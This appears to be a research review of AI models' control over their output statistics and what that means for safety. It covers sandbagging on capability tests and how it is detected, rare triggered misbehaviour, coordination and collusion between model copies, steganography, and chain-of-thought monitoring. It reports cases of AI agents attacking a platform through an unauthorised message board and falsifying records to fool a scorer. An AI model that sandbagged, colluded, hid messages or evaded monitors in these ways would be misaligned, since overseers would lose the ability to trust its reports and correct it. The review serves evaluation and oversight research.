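Later work found similar habits in other models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested overused participial clauses and nominalisations in every type of writing. The exception was Qwen models writing fiction from prompts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models increased the use of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, even when making minimal edits to someone else's essay.

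The signature also includes how models construct a story. *StoryScope* (2026) classified 61,608 stories using only narrative features, such as whether events happen in chronological order and whether the story states its theme openly. On macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, it scored 93.2% for separating human from AI stories and 68.4% for identifying which of six sources a story came from. AI stories tended to be more linear and tidier, and changing the vocabulary wouldn't alter that.

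### Habits that an instruction can name

Models are much better at avoiding a habit when the instruction names it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Say It!* with the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. Google's small Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words and their derived forms in 34% of descriptions when the prompt did not ban them, and in 91% when the prompt listed them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the ban in 97% of descriptions with reasoning and 72% without it. These figures cover only the final answers, not the written reasoning.

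A ban on a word is harder to follow when that word is the obvious one to use. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told Qwen2.5-7B not to use a particular word in each of 2,500 prompts and collected 40,000 responses. The model broke the rule in about 5% of responses when the word was unlikely without the instruction, and in 44% when it was very likely. Naming the word can backfire by making it more likely, which happened in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. But most failures happened because the instruction didn't lower the word's probability enough.

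Punctuation habits can also persist when a model is told to change its style. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 models for essays, then asked again, telling them to write plain prose without headings, lists or bold text. That formatting almost disappeared from every model's essays, but GPT-4.1's use of em dashes fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words. Meta's Llama models used none in either version. The instruction hadn't mentioned dashes, but some models kept using them even when Freeburg explicitly banned them.

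Developers can fix a specific stylistic habit, such as ChatGPT's use of em dashes. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in November 2025 that ChatGPT would follow custom instructions not to use em dashes. The article warns that the same request in an ordinary prompt may not work.

Models can keep most of their stylistic signature even when they obey a ban on formatting. Sun and colleagues told four open models to write in plain text without lists or bold type, and the models complied. A classifier's accuracy at identifying which model wrote a response fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Limiting responses to one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%.

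A model can also follow a ban on a stylistic feature more easily than it can match a set rate. For example, it must give em dashes a probability close to zero everywhere to avoid them. Using three per 1,000 words is harder because the model must sometimes use one and usually not, which resembles the coin-flip problem.

### Imitating a particular writer

To imitate a writer, a model must find the writer's habits in examples and reproduce all of them at about the right rates. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and had to write another in the same style about a different type of product.

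Gupta and Ishihara measured success with a separate program that converts a text's style into a list of numbers and calculates the distance between two texts. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation passed if its distance was below 0.265. Any two real reviews by the same chosen author met that standard, because the researchers had selected people with consistent styles.

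Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5%, and no other model passed more than 1.5%. GPT-5.2's imitations were on average 0.45 away from the author's reviews, further than a typical review by a different person. Detailed style guidance made little difference for most models.

Gemini's higher score came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the examples, while two sets of reviews by the same people had only 58 exact matches. A prompt that explicitly forbade copying reduced Gemini's count only to 690.

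The imitations also kept the models' own signatures. A classifier choosing between the six models and human authors identified the source correctly about 87% of the time. It had trained on other imitations by the same models, which made the task easier than if it had never seen their imitations before.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested imitations of more than 400 everyday authors and found partial success with news and email but poor results with blogs and forums. A good imitation also has to match the distribution of a writer's styles, not just the average. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that people's writing varies from one passage to the next, so imitations that are much more uniform fail.

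Training a model on an author's work seems to change its stylistic signature far more than putting examples in a prompt. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages of up to 450 words by professionally trained writers and by AI models, each imitating one of 50 award-winning authors. AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models, but 3% of those from models fine-tuned on the author's books. Expert and general readers both preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the human writers'.

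Fine-tuning can adjust many habits together, including ones that nobody could describe in a prompt. For coins and dice, too, training did much more than rewording the request. But the detectors only judged whether a passage looked AI-written, so a low detection rate doesn't prove that the passage matched the author's style or that a specialized classifier couldn't identify the model. The result also depended on additional training by a developer, so it doesn't show that a model can change its own style on request.

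### People who disguise their writing

People can also try to hide their style, and early results suggested that they do it well. In *Adversarial stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) studied attempts to defeat stylometry, which identifies authors by measuring their style. They released two collections of texts from such attempts, by 57 authors in total. In *Privacy & Stylometry*, a talk about the research, Brennan reported that people unfamiliar with stylometry had reduced its accuracy to chance or below. Accuracy can fall below chance if a disguise makes a text resemble the writing of a particular other author.

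*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) obtained the same results as the original study, but concluded that they overstate how well the disguises work because the study had no control group. People in a control group would write new texts without trying to hide their style. If a program also recognised them less often, part of the apparent effect would come from the new writing task.

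Recognition has also improved since then. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. Success depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of texts by people who were completely unfamiliar to it. Desai and colleagues also found that rewriting a text with AI only partly protected its human author's identity, because clues in the content remained.

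These reviewers and writers weren't disguising their style, so the results don't show how well a deliberate disguise would work against a current model. The studies also don't show whether people or models are better at hiding their style. Comparing them would require the same writing task and the same recogniser for both.

### Traits passed on through numbers

A model's habits can also spread to other models through training data. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen base model on responses from Llama and another on responses from Gemma. A classifier distinguished the two copies with 98.9% accuracy. When they instead trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above chance (50%).

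In these cases, the new model could copy a style directly from the text. Subliminal learning is stranger because the training data seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then had it continue number sequences such as 845, 778, 982. They then took a "student" model built on the same base model and fine-tuned it on the teacher's number lists. The lists never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and even made cat puns.

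For this to work, the cat prompt must have slightly changed which numbers the teacher wrote. Nobody asked the teacher to put a message in the numbers, and a person reading the lists would see nothing about cats. The shared base model probably matters because the two models start with similar internal connections between numbers and other topics, so training the student to predict the teacher's numbers can also move its other behaviour towards the teacher's.

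Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers later found it in Gemma 3 4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the cause in the GPT models is less certain. The dispute is about which training methods allow a student to pick up the trait. If a student can learn it from the lists under at least one method, the numbers must contain information about it.

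## What this means for tests of model ability

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that deliberately underperforms on these tests, which is called sandbagging, looks safer than it is.

Failing every question would look suspicious, so a model that sandbags convincingly has to control its output statistics to get a plausible score. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions and aims to score 60. It has to know which 90 it would get right, then miss a third of them. If each question comes in a separate call, the model can't count its earlier misses, so it would have to miss each question it can answer with probability 1/3, as with the weighted coin. Even if it did this perfectly, its score would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

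The wrong answers also have to look like honest mistakes. Weaker models mostly fail the hard questions, so a model that misses easy and hard ones equally often will stand out. A model could avoid random choices by missing only questions above a certain difficulty, but it would then have to judge how hard each question is compared with others it can't see.

### Asking for a particular score

Van der Weij and colleagues published an influential early study, *AI Sandbagging*, in 2024. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they told a model to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The model did so, but it answered correctly under a control prompt. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, adds that the models kept their general performance while failing the dangerous questions.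 Cacioli also reports that the 2024 study found that a model or the people handling it could shape test scores arbitrarily.

*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes a study that gave a model a reason to underperform. The prompt said that the model's goal was to advance mathematics research, but that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of the answers right. The model did worse with this warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Staying at or below 50% is easier than hitting a target score, because any score in that range will do.

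*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a more direct test of control. Researchers measure a model's normal accuracy, ask it for a series of evenly spaced target scores, and compare the results. According to the 2026 version of the report, models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbagging in this kind of test. This is partly due to the test's design, since a model that lowers its score on request is following instructions.

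In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked recent frontier models to answer four-option reasoning questions at a set percentage of their normal ability. The models responded to the requests but missed the targets badly.

| Requested share of normal score | Target score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | – | 96.8% | 97.6% |
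| 80% | About 78% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | About 58% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | About 39% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | About 29% | – | 1.2% |
| 20% | About 19% | 1.2% | – |

Both models stayed near their best score when the requested score was above half and dropped sharply when it was below. This looks much like the step other researchers found when they asked for weighted coin flips. Telling one frontier model to answer as a beginner produced a more natural-looking result, a score of 32% with varied errors. But the size of the drop differed between the two models tested, and this kind of prompt doesn't let the user choose a score.

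Fine-tuning allowed much more precise control. Gan and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3.5-4B on answers from a weaker model, then adjusted how strongly this training changed the model. On new reasoning questions, they came within 1.9 percentage points of their target scores on average. Because the researchers controlled the score, this result shows what a developer could do rather than what a model can do by itself. The control was also specific to the test, as a setting chosen on the reasoning questions missed its target by an average of 14 points on two other benchmarks.

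### Scores below chance

A very low score can show that a model knows the answers. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that average. A guessing model would score 10 or less only about once in 7,300 tests, so a model that scores 10 is almost certainly using information about the correct answers to avoid them.

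This calculation assumes that the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions. If D is correct for only 10 of the 100 questions, a model that always answers D will score 10 without knowing anything. Gan and colleagues give the general rule. If p is the share of correct answers at each position and q is the share of the model's answers there, a model that knows nothing has an expected score of

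Σ p × q, summed over the positions.

This can't be lower than the smallest p. A tester can therefore raise the floor to 25% by making each position correct equally often.

Claude's score of 22.4% in the table is close enough to 25% that random guessing could explain it, but the scores of 12.8% and 1.2% are far too low for that. These two scores don't show that either model intended to deceive anyone, because both were prompted to underperform. A clerical error could also produce a very low score, since an honest and capable model will score close to zero if the answer key is shifted by one position.

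A score above chance doesn't rule out sandbagging, though. A model that can get 90 questions right but deliberately gets only 50 won't trigger this check.

### Lessons from people who feign memory loss

Psychologists have long used the same reasoning to test people who may be feigning an impairment, for example to win compensation. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes one widely used test, the Test of Memory Malingering. The person sees 50 drawings and then picks each one out from a pair. Someone with no memory of the drawings would guess and get about 25 right. The chance of getting 17 or fewer right by guessing is under 2%, so a score that low suggests that the person recognised the drawings and chose the wrong ones.

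*Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* (Bigler, 2014) treats a score significantly below chance as the defining sign of malingering (faking or exaggerating symptoms for gain). *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls such a score the best determinant of malingering.

But many people who feign an impairment don't score below chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that the below-chance criterion caught 40% to 60% of feigners in laboratory studies. Around 45% to 50% of feigners mixed right and wrong answers so that they would seem to be guessing. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) found that, among 1,032 people undergoing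 forensic assessment, several tests were more likely than one to produce a below-chance result.

Clinicians also use cut-offs far above chance. On the Test of Memory Malingering, a score of 45 or less out of 50 raises suspicion, because people with real impairments usually find such tests easy. The same approach could work for models, since failing simple programming questions needs an explanation when a model can write complex software.

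The higher cut-off catches more people who are faking but also produces more doubtful cases. Bigler notes that in some studies 20% or more of patients with brain injuries may have scored below the cut-off but well above chance. One patient had clear frontal lobe damage, which can reduce motivation, and scored 78% on a test with a cut-off of 85%. A model can also fail easy questions without underperforming on purpose, for example because the answer format is confusing.

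People who know how a test works can defeat it. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* reports that 48% of US lawyers thought they should tell clients about psychological tests, and that information about these tests is easy to find online. Models may have a similar advantage because their training data can include published descriptions of sandbagging checks.

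Orthey and colleagues tested whether too many switches between right and wrong answers could reveal people who were imitating guessing. They told 73 students to fake red-green colour blindness over 100 trials and compared their answers with those of simulated guessers. When one student was compared with one guesser, the student had the more suspicious score 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the colours varied in how faint they looked, this fell to 58%, which was not significantly better than chance. The check is unlikely to help when a model answers each question in a separate call, without access to its earlier answers.

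### Small models didn't avoid the right answers

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) applied the below-chance test to three small models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would give 10%. When Cacioli told the models to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%.

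Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly did not follow the general instruction to underperform. But they could avoid correct answers. When they were prompted to choose the least likely answer, Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%. Together with the scores from Claude and Gemini, these scores suggest that the result of the below-chance check depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt.

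The third model, Llama-3-8B, did underperform, but mainly by favouring certain letters. In the follow-up study, Cacioli rotated the answer options to check whether the letters or their contents mattered. Llama chose E for 51% of questions before the rotation and 50% after it, even though E now held different answers. Its overall accuracy had fallen from 38% to 22%, but it got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and only 4% when it was at A.

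A tester could therefore check whether a model's answers are concentrated on a few letters. Cacioli warns that only one model showed this pattern, that the false alarm rate is unknown, and that a model that chooses wrong answers by their content wouldn't show it.

### Errors that don't fit the score

A model's errors can look suspicious even when its score doesn't. Gan and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with a naturally weaker one at about the same accuracy. The fine-tuned model still solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15% for the weaker model. It also gave its most common answer letter 46% of the time, compared with 27% for the weaker model. At the lowest scores, 97% of the fine-tuned model's new errors were on D.

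These differences didn't appear everywhere. People who sorted the models' reasoning errors into categories found the same mix in both models. On tasks that involved calling software tools, the fine-tuned model's errors closely resembled the weaker model's. Gan and colleagues also found that someone who knows about the letter check can weaken it.

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, gives a more general way to look for strange errors. It estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

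1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1 and θ = 1, a model has a 95% chance on an easy question with b = −2 and a 12% chance on a hard one with b = 3. It would pass the easy question and fail the hard one about 84% of the time, and do the reverse only about 0.6% of the time. A person-fit statistic combines such probabilities over the whole test and flags unlikely patterns.

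In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this kind of model to responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They tested the person-fit check on harmful requests, where refusing counted as the correct answer. To simulate sandbagging, they told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models were therefore hiding unsafe behaviour rather than ability, but the statistical problem is similar.

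| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harmful request | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every request | 35% |

A model that changes its behaviour everywhere is hard to catch because its answers look like those of an honest model with a different ability. Comparing a new ability estimate with an older one for the same model caught 84% of these runs, and using both checks caught 94% to 97% of runs in every condition. But the comparison requires an earlier measurement from when the model answered honestly, which doesn't exist for a model that has always sandbagged. The researchers also didn't test models trained to evade the checks.

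The researchers set the person-fit check to flag 10% of honest models. If a tester ran it on 100 honest models and two sandbaggers, about 10 of the roughly 12 flagged models would be honest. The check is useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone is weak evidence of sandbagging.

### The auditing games

The strongest test of detection so far produced mostly negative results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations split into two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the abilities. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages, meant to raise false suspicions. The blue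 team had to identify which models were sandbagging without knowing how many there were.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read responses, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the one model they were confident should be deployed was a sandbagger that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model.

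In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one harmless model, but they became less sure about the sandbagger they had caught earlier. Their final result was two correct out of five.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Training on a different test didn't reliably work. The blue team ran out of time to fine-tune the second sandbagger on the test where it underperformed, but later analysis suggests that doing so would have exposed it. The same training also improved some harmless models, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

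Testers can often avoid this problem because they usually need to know what a model can do, whether or not it was hiding that ability. They can train a copy on a few correct answers and use its score. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for now, but warn that it may restore ability more easily in their password-controlled models than in a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Their study also used only one blue team and few models, so it can't give reliable detection rates.

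Asking a model whether it sandbags is an unreliable alternative. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three and Llama 3.1 8B on six, while three other models did not falsely confess.

*Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect partly because testers have to compare a model's score with an ability they may not know. The researchers avoided this problem by using harmless data-analysis questions, on which a model has little reason to hide its normal ability. They told the model that it had already answered 10 questions correctly, and that any model with more than 10 correct answers would be trained to remove dangerous abilities. A lower score under this threat shows that a model is willing to sandbag, but not that it has done so on a real test. Because the prompt includes the number of correct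 answers so far, the model only has to fail the next question and doesn't need to control a rate.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A model could also pass a safety test because it misbehaves too rarely for the testers to see it. If the model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence makes this probability 0.05, and it is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

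After 1,000 clean trials, testers can therefore conclude only that the rate is below about 0.3%, or one in 333. The table shows the possibilities that remain.

| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance | Expected cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 63% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10% | About 30,000 | 100 |
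| 0.001% | 1% | About 300,000 | 10 |

Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The first question also matters for models, because if a checker detects only half of all cases, the bound after 1,000 clean trials doubles to about 0.6%.

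The trials also have to be independent. If the behaviour depends mainly on the prompt, running ten prompts 100 times each may provide little more information than running each once. With greedy decoding, repeating a prompt adds almost no information. Ten trials without the behaviour only show that its rate is below about 26%.

Most importantly, the rate of misbehavior has to be the same in testing and in use. A model that misbehaves only after a particular trigger could pass any number of trials that lack the trigger, then misbehave every time it appears in use.

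*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some frontier models can act at very low requested rates. This weakens any safety argument that relies on models being unable to do so deliberately. The models were following instructions, so the result is not evidence that they intend to act this way on their own.

Testers can get more from a limited number of trials by varying the prompts and concentrating on situations where misbehaviour would do the most harm. They can also keep checking after release, when there are far more uses to examine. A million uses with no detected misbehaviour would put its rate below about three in a million, provided the checker catches every case and the uses are independent.

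## What this means for collusion and monitoring

Developers often run many copies of one model at once, and use AI models to check the work of other models. Copies could coordinate on something that nobody authorised, and a model could hide its plans from the people or programs that monitor it. Both depend partly on how well models control their output statistics. However, poor control can also make it easier for copies to agree, because a model asked to simulate a coin flip tends to favour one answer, and its copies favour the same one.

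### Matching without a message

Suppose two copies of a model must name the same number without communicating. If each copy gives answer k with probability pₖ, the probability that they match is

Σ pₖ², summed over all answers.

If two copies of a model each choose uniformly from 1 to 100, they will pick the same number 1% of the time. When asked for a random number in that range, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, so two copies would match at least 0.78², or about 61%, of the time without trying. If the copies had to give different numbers, they would succeed 99% of the time with uniform choices and at most about 39% of the time with GPT-4o's choices.

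Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave both tasks to 16 models and 301 people. The questions were open-ended, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching another participant or for differing from one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
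|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of a model were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Collapse doesn't explain all of their success at matching, because the models also changed their answers to suit the task. They chose the number 1 in about 6% of responses when asked for any positive number, but in 79% when they had to match. The number 1 is a focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out when they can't discuss the choice. Gemma 3 27B, however, didn't adjust. Two copies of it agreed 92% or 93% of the time in all three conditions, including the one that rewarded them for differing.

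Models coordinate less reliably when the focal point depends on culture. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam set, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham set. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Two copies that saw different orders would then give different answers.

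### Spreading out without a message

Matching has no upper limit, since copies that always give the same answer always succeed. Differing does have one. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if N copies choose independently from the same distribution over K options, the probability that they all choose differently is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Two copies choosing between two options differ at most half the time, and four copies choosing among four options all pick different ones at most about 9% of the time. Copies reach these limits by choosing uniformly at random.

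Models usually fall well short of the limit because they don't choose uniformly. In the study by Ballestero and colleagues, the models' written reasoning showed that they mostly understood the task and looked for obscure answers, but an obscure answer doesn't help if the other copy picks the same one. Two copies matched 27% of the time when they were rewarded for differing, and 12% of the time when they were told to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random. So the models could have done better, but they didn't adopt this method by themselves.

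The same weakness can cause crowding when many agents share a resource. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led most of the AI agents to crowd onto one road, even though an agent could have gained by switching. All-human groups stayed close to an even split. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that AI agents sharing a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

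Copies can escape the limit if something distinguishes them. Yuan and colleagues had two copies collect coloured balls, where a ball counted only if exactly one copy chose it. Labelling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help by itself, and at temperature 0 the copies never finished the task. The researchers then prompted each copy to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that matched its role. Across a wider set of tasks, some of which required choosing the same target, this succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for prompting each copy to predict what the other would do.

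Some newer models seem to use such differences without special instructions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves. A score of 0 matches a standard equilibrium for players who choose independently, and 1 is the best possible joint result. In games that reward the copies for choosing differently, several small open models scored below −0.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two identical copies choosing independently between two actions can't score near 1, so something must have distinguished them. The most likely explanation is that the researchers queried one as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. The models wrote down a probability for each action instead of picking one, so the result doesn't show that they can randomise.

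These results bear on collusion because some plans would need only one copy of a model to act. If a plan requires exactly one of ten copies to break a rule, and nothing distinguishes the copies, their best strategy is for each to act with probability 1/10. Even then, exactly one acts only 39% of the time. Copies that can't hold a 10% rate would do worse, although some frontier models can act at very low requested rates. If each copy has its own number or job title, they don't need randomness, because they can all conclude that, for example, number 1 should act.

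### Hidden messages in theory

Copies could also coordinate by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which is a form of steganography. In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a statistical definition of how secure such hiding is, based on the relative entropy D between ordinary text and text that carries a message. Relative entropy is another name for the KL divergence used in training.

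*Communications approach to image steganography* (2002) explains that hiding is perfectly secure when ordinary and message-carrying data have identical statistics, so that D is zero. No statistical test can then do better than guessing, however many texts an observer collects.

If D is above zero, an observer who never raises a false alarm must still miss at least a fraction e⁻ᴰ of the message-carrying texts. When D is 0.01, that is 99% of them. But D adds up over independent texts, so for a batch of 1,000 it reaches 10, and the minimum chance of missing the batch falls to about 0.005%. A sender with a small statistical flaw therefore becomes easier to detect as it writes more, just as many weak habits together reveal which model wrote a text.

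To hide a message perfectly, a model must let the message determine which text it writes without changing its output distribution. This is much harder than simulating a 70/30 coin flip, because the model must match its usual probabilities over whole texts. Its usual output must also vary. If a model always answers 42, it can only send a message by sometimes giving another answer, which would change the distribution. Collapse therefore leaves little room to hide a message in short answers, but long texts still vary a great deal.

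Current evidence suggests that models have a limited and unreliable ability to hide messages deliberately. Subliminal learning shows that text can carry information people don't notice, but the teacher model in those experiments wasn't asked to send anything.

### Coordination on a message board

Agents may not need hidden signals if they can find an ordinary way to communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The board used a software package store that all the agents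 could reach. The agents coordinated through these written messages, not through statistical signals in their outputs.

Messages also let the agents divide up work, which is hard for identical copies to do without communicating. Agents gave themselves different names, and one assigned tasks to many others after noticing that too many were duplicating each other's work.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified results from software commands, all on a small scale. The agents did this by tampering with the system that ran the commands, so they didn't need precise control over their own text. They made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, in which they often stated their plans openly. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to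 train models on their reasoning, but isn't sure.

### Control over written reasoning

Developers can have one model read another's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. This works less well if the monitored model can change its reasoning to mislead the monitor. Researchers measure this ability by giving models instructions about the form of their reasoning.

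OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a collection of more than 13,000 such tasks. Each pairs a problem in science, programming or another field with one instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain relevant words, using only lowercase letters, or adding a given word to every sentence. Across 13 models, the share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, note that models readily follow the same kinds of instruction in their final answers.

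An earlier test, *ReasonIF* (2025), included instructions about the language, format and length of the reasoning. The best open model followed fewer than 25% of them, and compliance fell as the problems got harder.

Larger open models had somewhat more control in OpenAI's tests, but the gains levelled off. Reinforcement learning reduced control, and one small open model's score fell more than tenfold as it trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

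Control also fell when models reasoned for longer, perhaps partly because a longer text offers more chances to make a mistake. A model that breaks a rule in 1% of its sentences would write 10 sentences without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 300 sentences only about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore compares models at equal lengths. When the reasoning was 50,000 characters long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 0.2% of cases, compared with 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

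Weak control helps monitors because a single slip can expose a plan. A model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning will probably struggle to keep out every sign of what it intends to do. But this is an inference, because the tests measure whether models follow a user's instructions, not whether a model with a harmful goal could hide it.

### How the limits could weaken

Van Deventer and colleagues found that control is low partly because nearly all the probability at the start of the reasoning falls on one word. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, gave the opening word "Okay" a probability above 99%. Telling them to write in capitals or number their sentences made openings that followed the instruction more likely, but the combined probability of those openings stayed below 0.25%, far too low to change the output.

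When the researchers blocked the usual openings and showed the models an example, average compliance rose from 8% to 49% for Qwen and from 3% to 37% for OLMo. A model with a low score can therefore still have an ability that appears once it gets past its first word. Van Deventer and colleagues also cite studies in which a little fine-tuning or stronger prompting increased control.

Most of this gain came from tasks that add something to the reasoning or change its style. The gain was less consistent on tasks that require leaving information out, which is closer to what a model would need to do to hide a plan. The two abilities also seem partly separate. Across 12 models, those better at adding text or changing style tended to be worse at leaving things out. On a physics test, monitors followed the reasoning better in models that were good at adding and restyling, and less well in models that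 were good at leaving things out. With only 12 models, these correlations are weak evidence, but they suggest that a single average score for control could be misleading.

The limits on coordination could weaken too. A tool that supplies random numbers lets copies of a model spread out across different choices, giving the copies distinct roles removes the need for randomness, and training has already taught small models to match stated distributions much more closely. But GPT-5.5's low scores show that a more capable model doesn't automatically gain control over its reasoning. A developer could still accidentally teach a model to conceal things, for example by rewarding reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI says it avoids training directly on the reasoning of its frontier models, and it has begun to publish control scores for new models as an early warning.

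A model's reasoning can also omit something important without any deliberate control. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 answered health questions that sometimes included the patient's own diagnosis. In its reasoning, GPT-5.5 was wary of that diagnosis and didn't visibly rely on it, so the monitor reasonably concluded that the diagnosis hadn't affected the answer. Yet GPT-5.5 chose the patient's diagnosis more often when the question included it.
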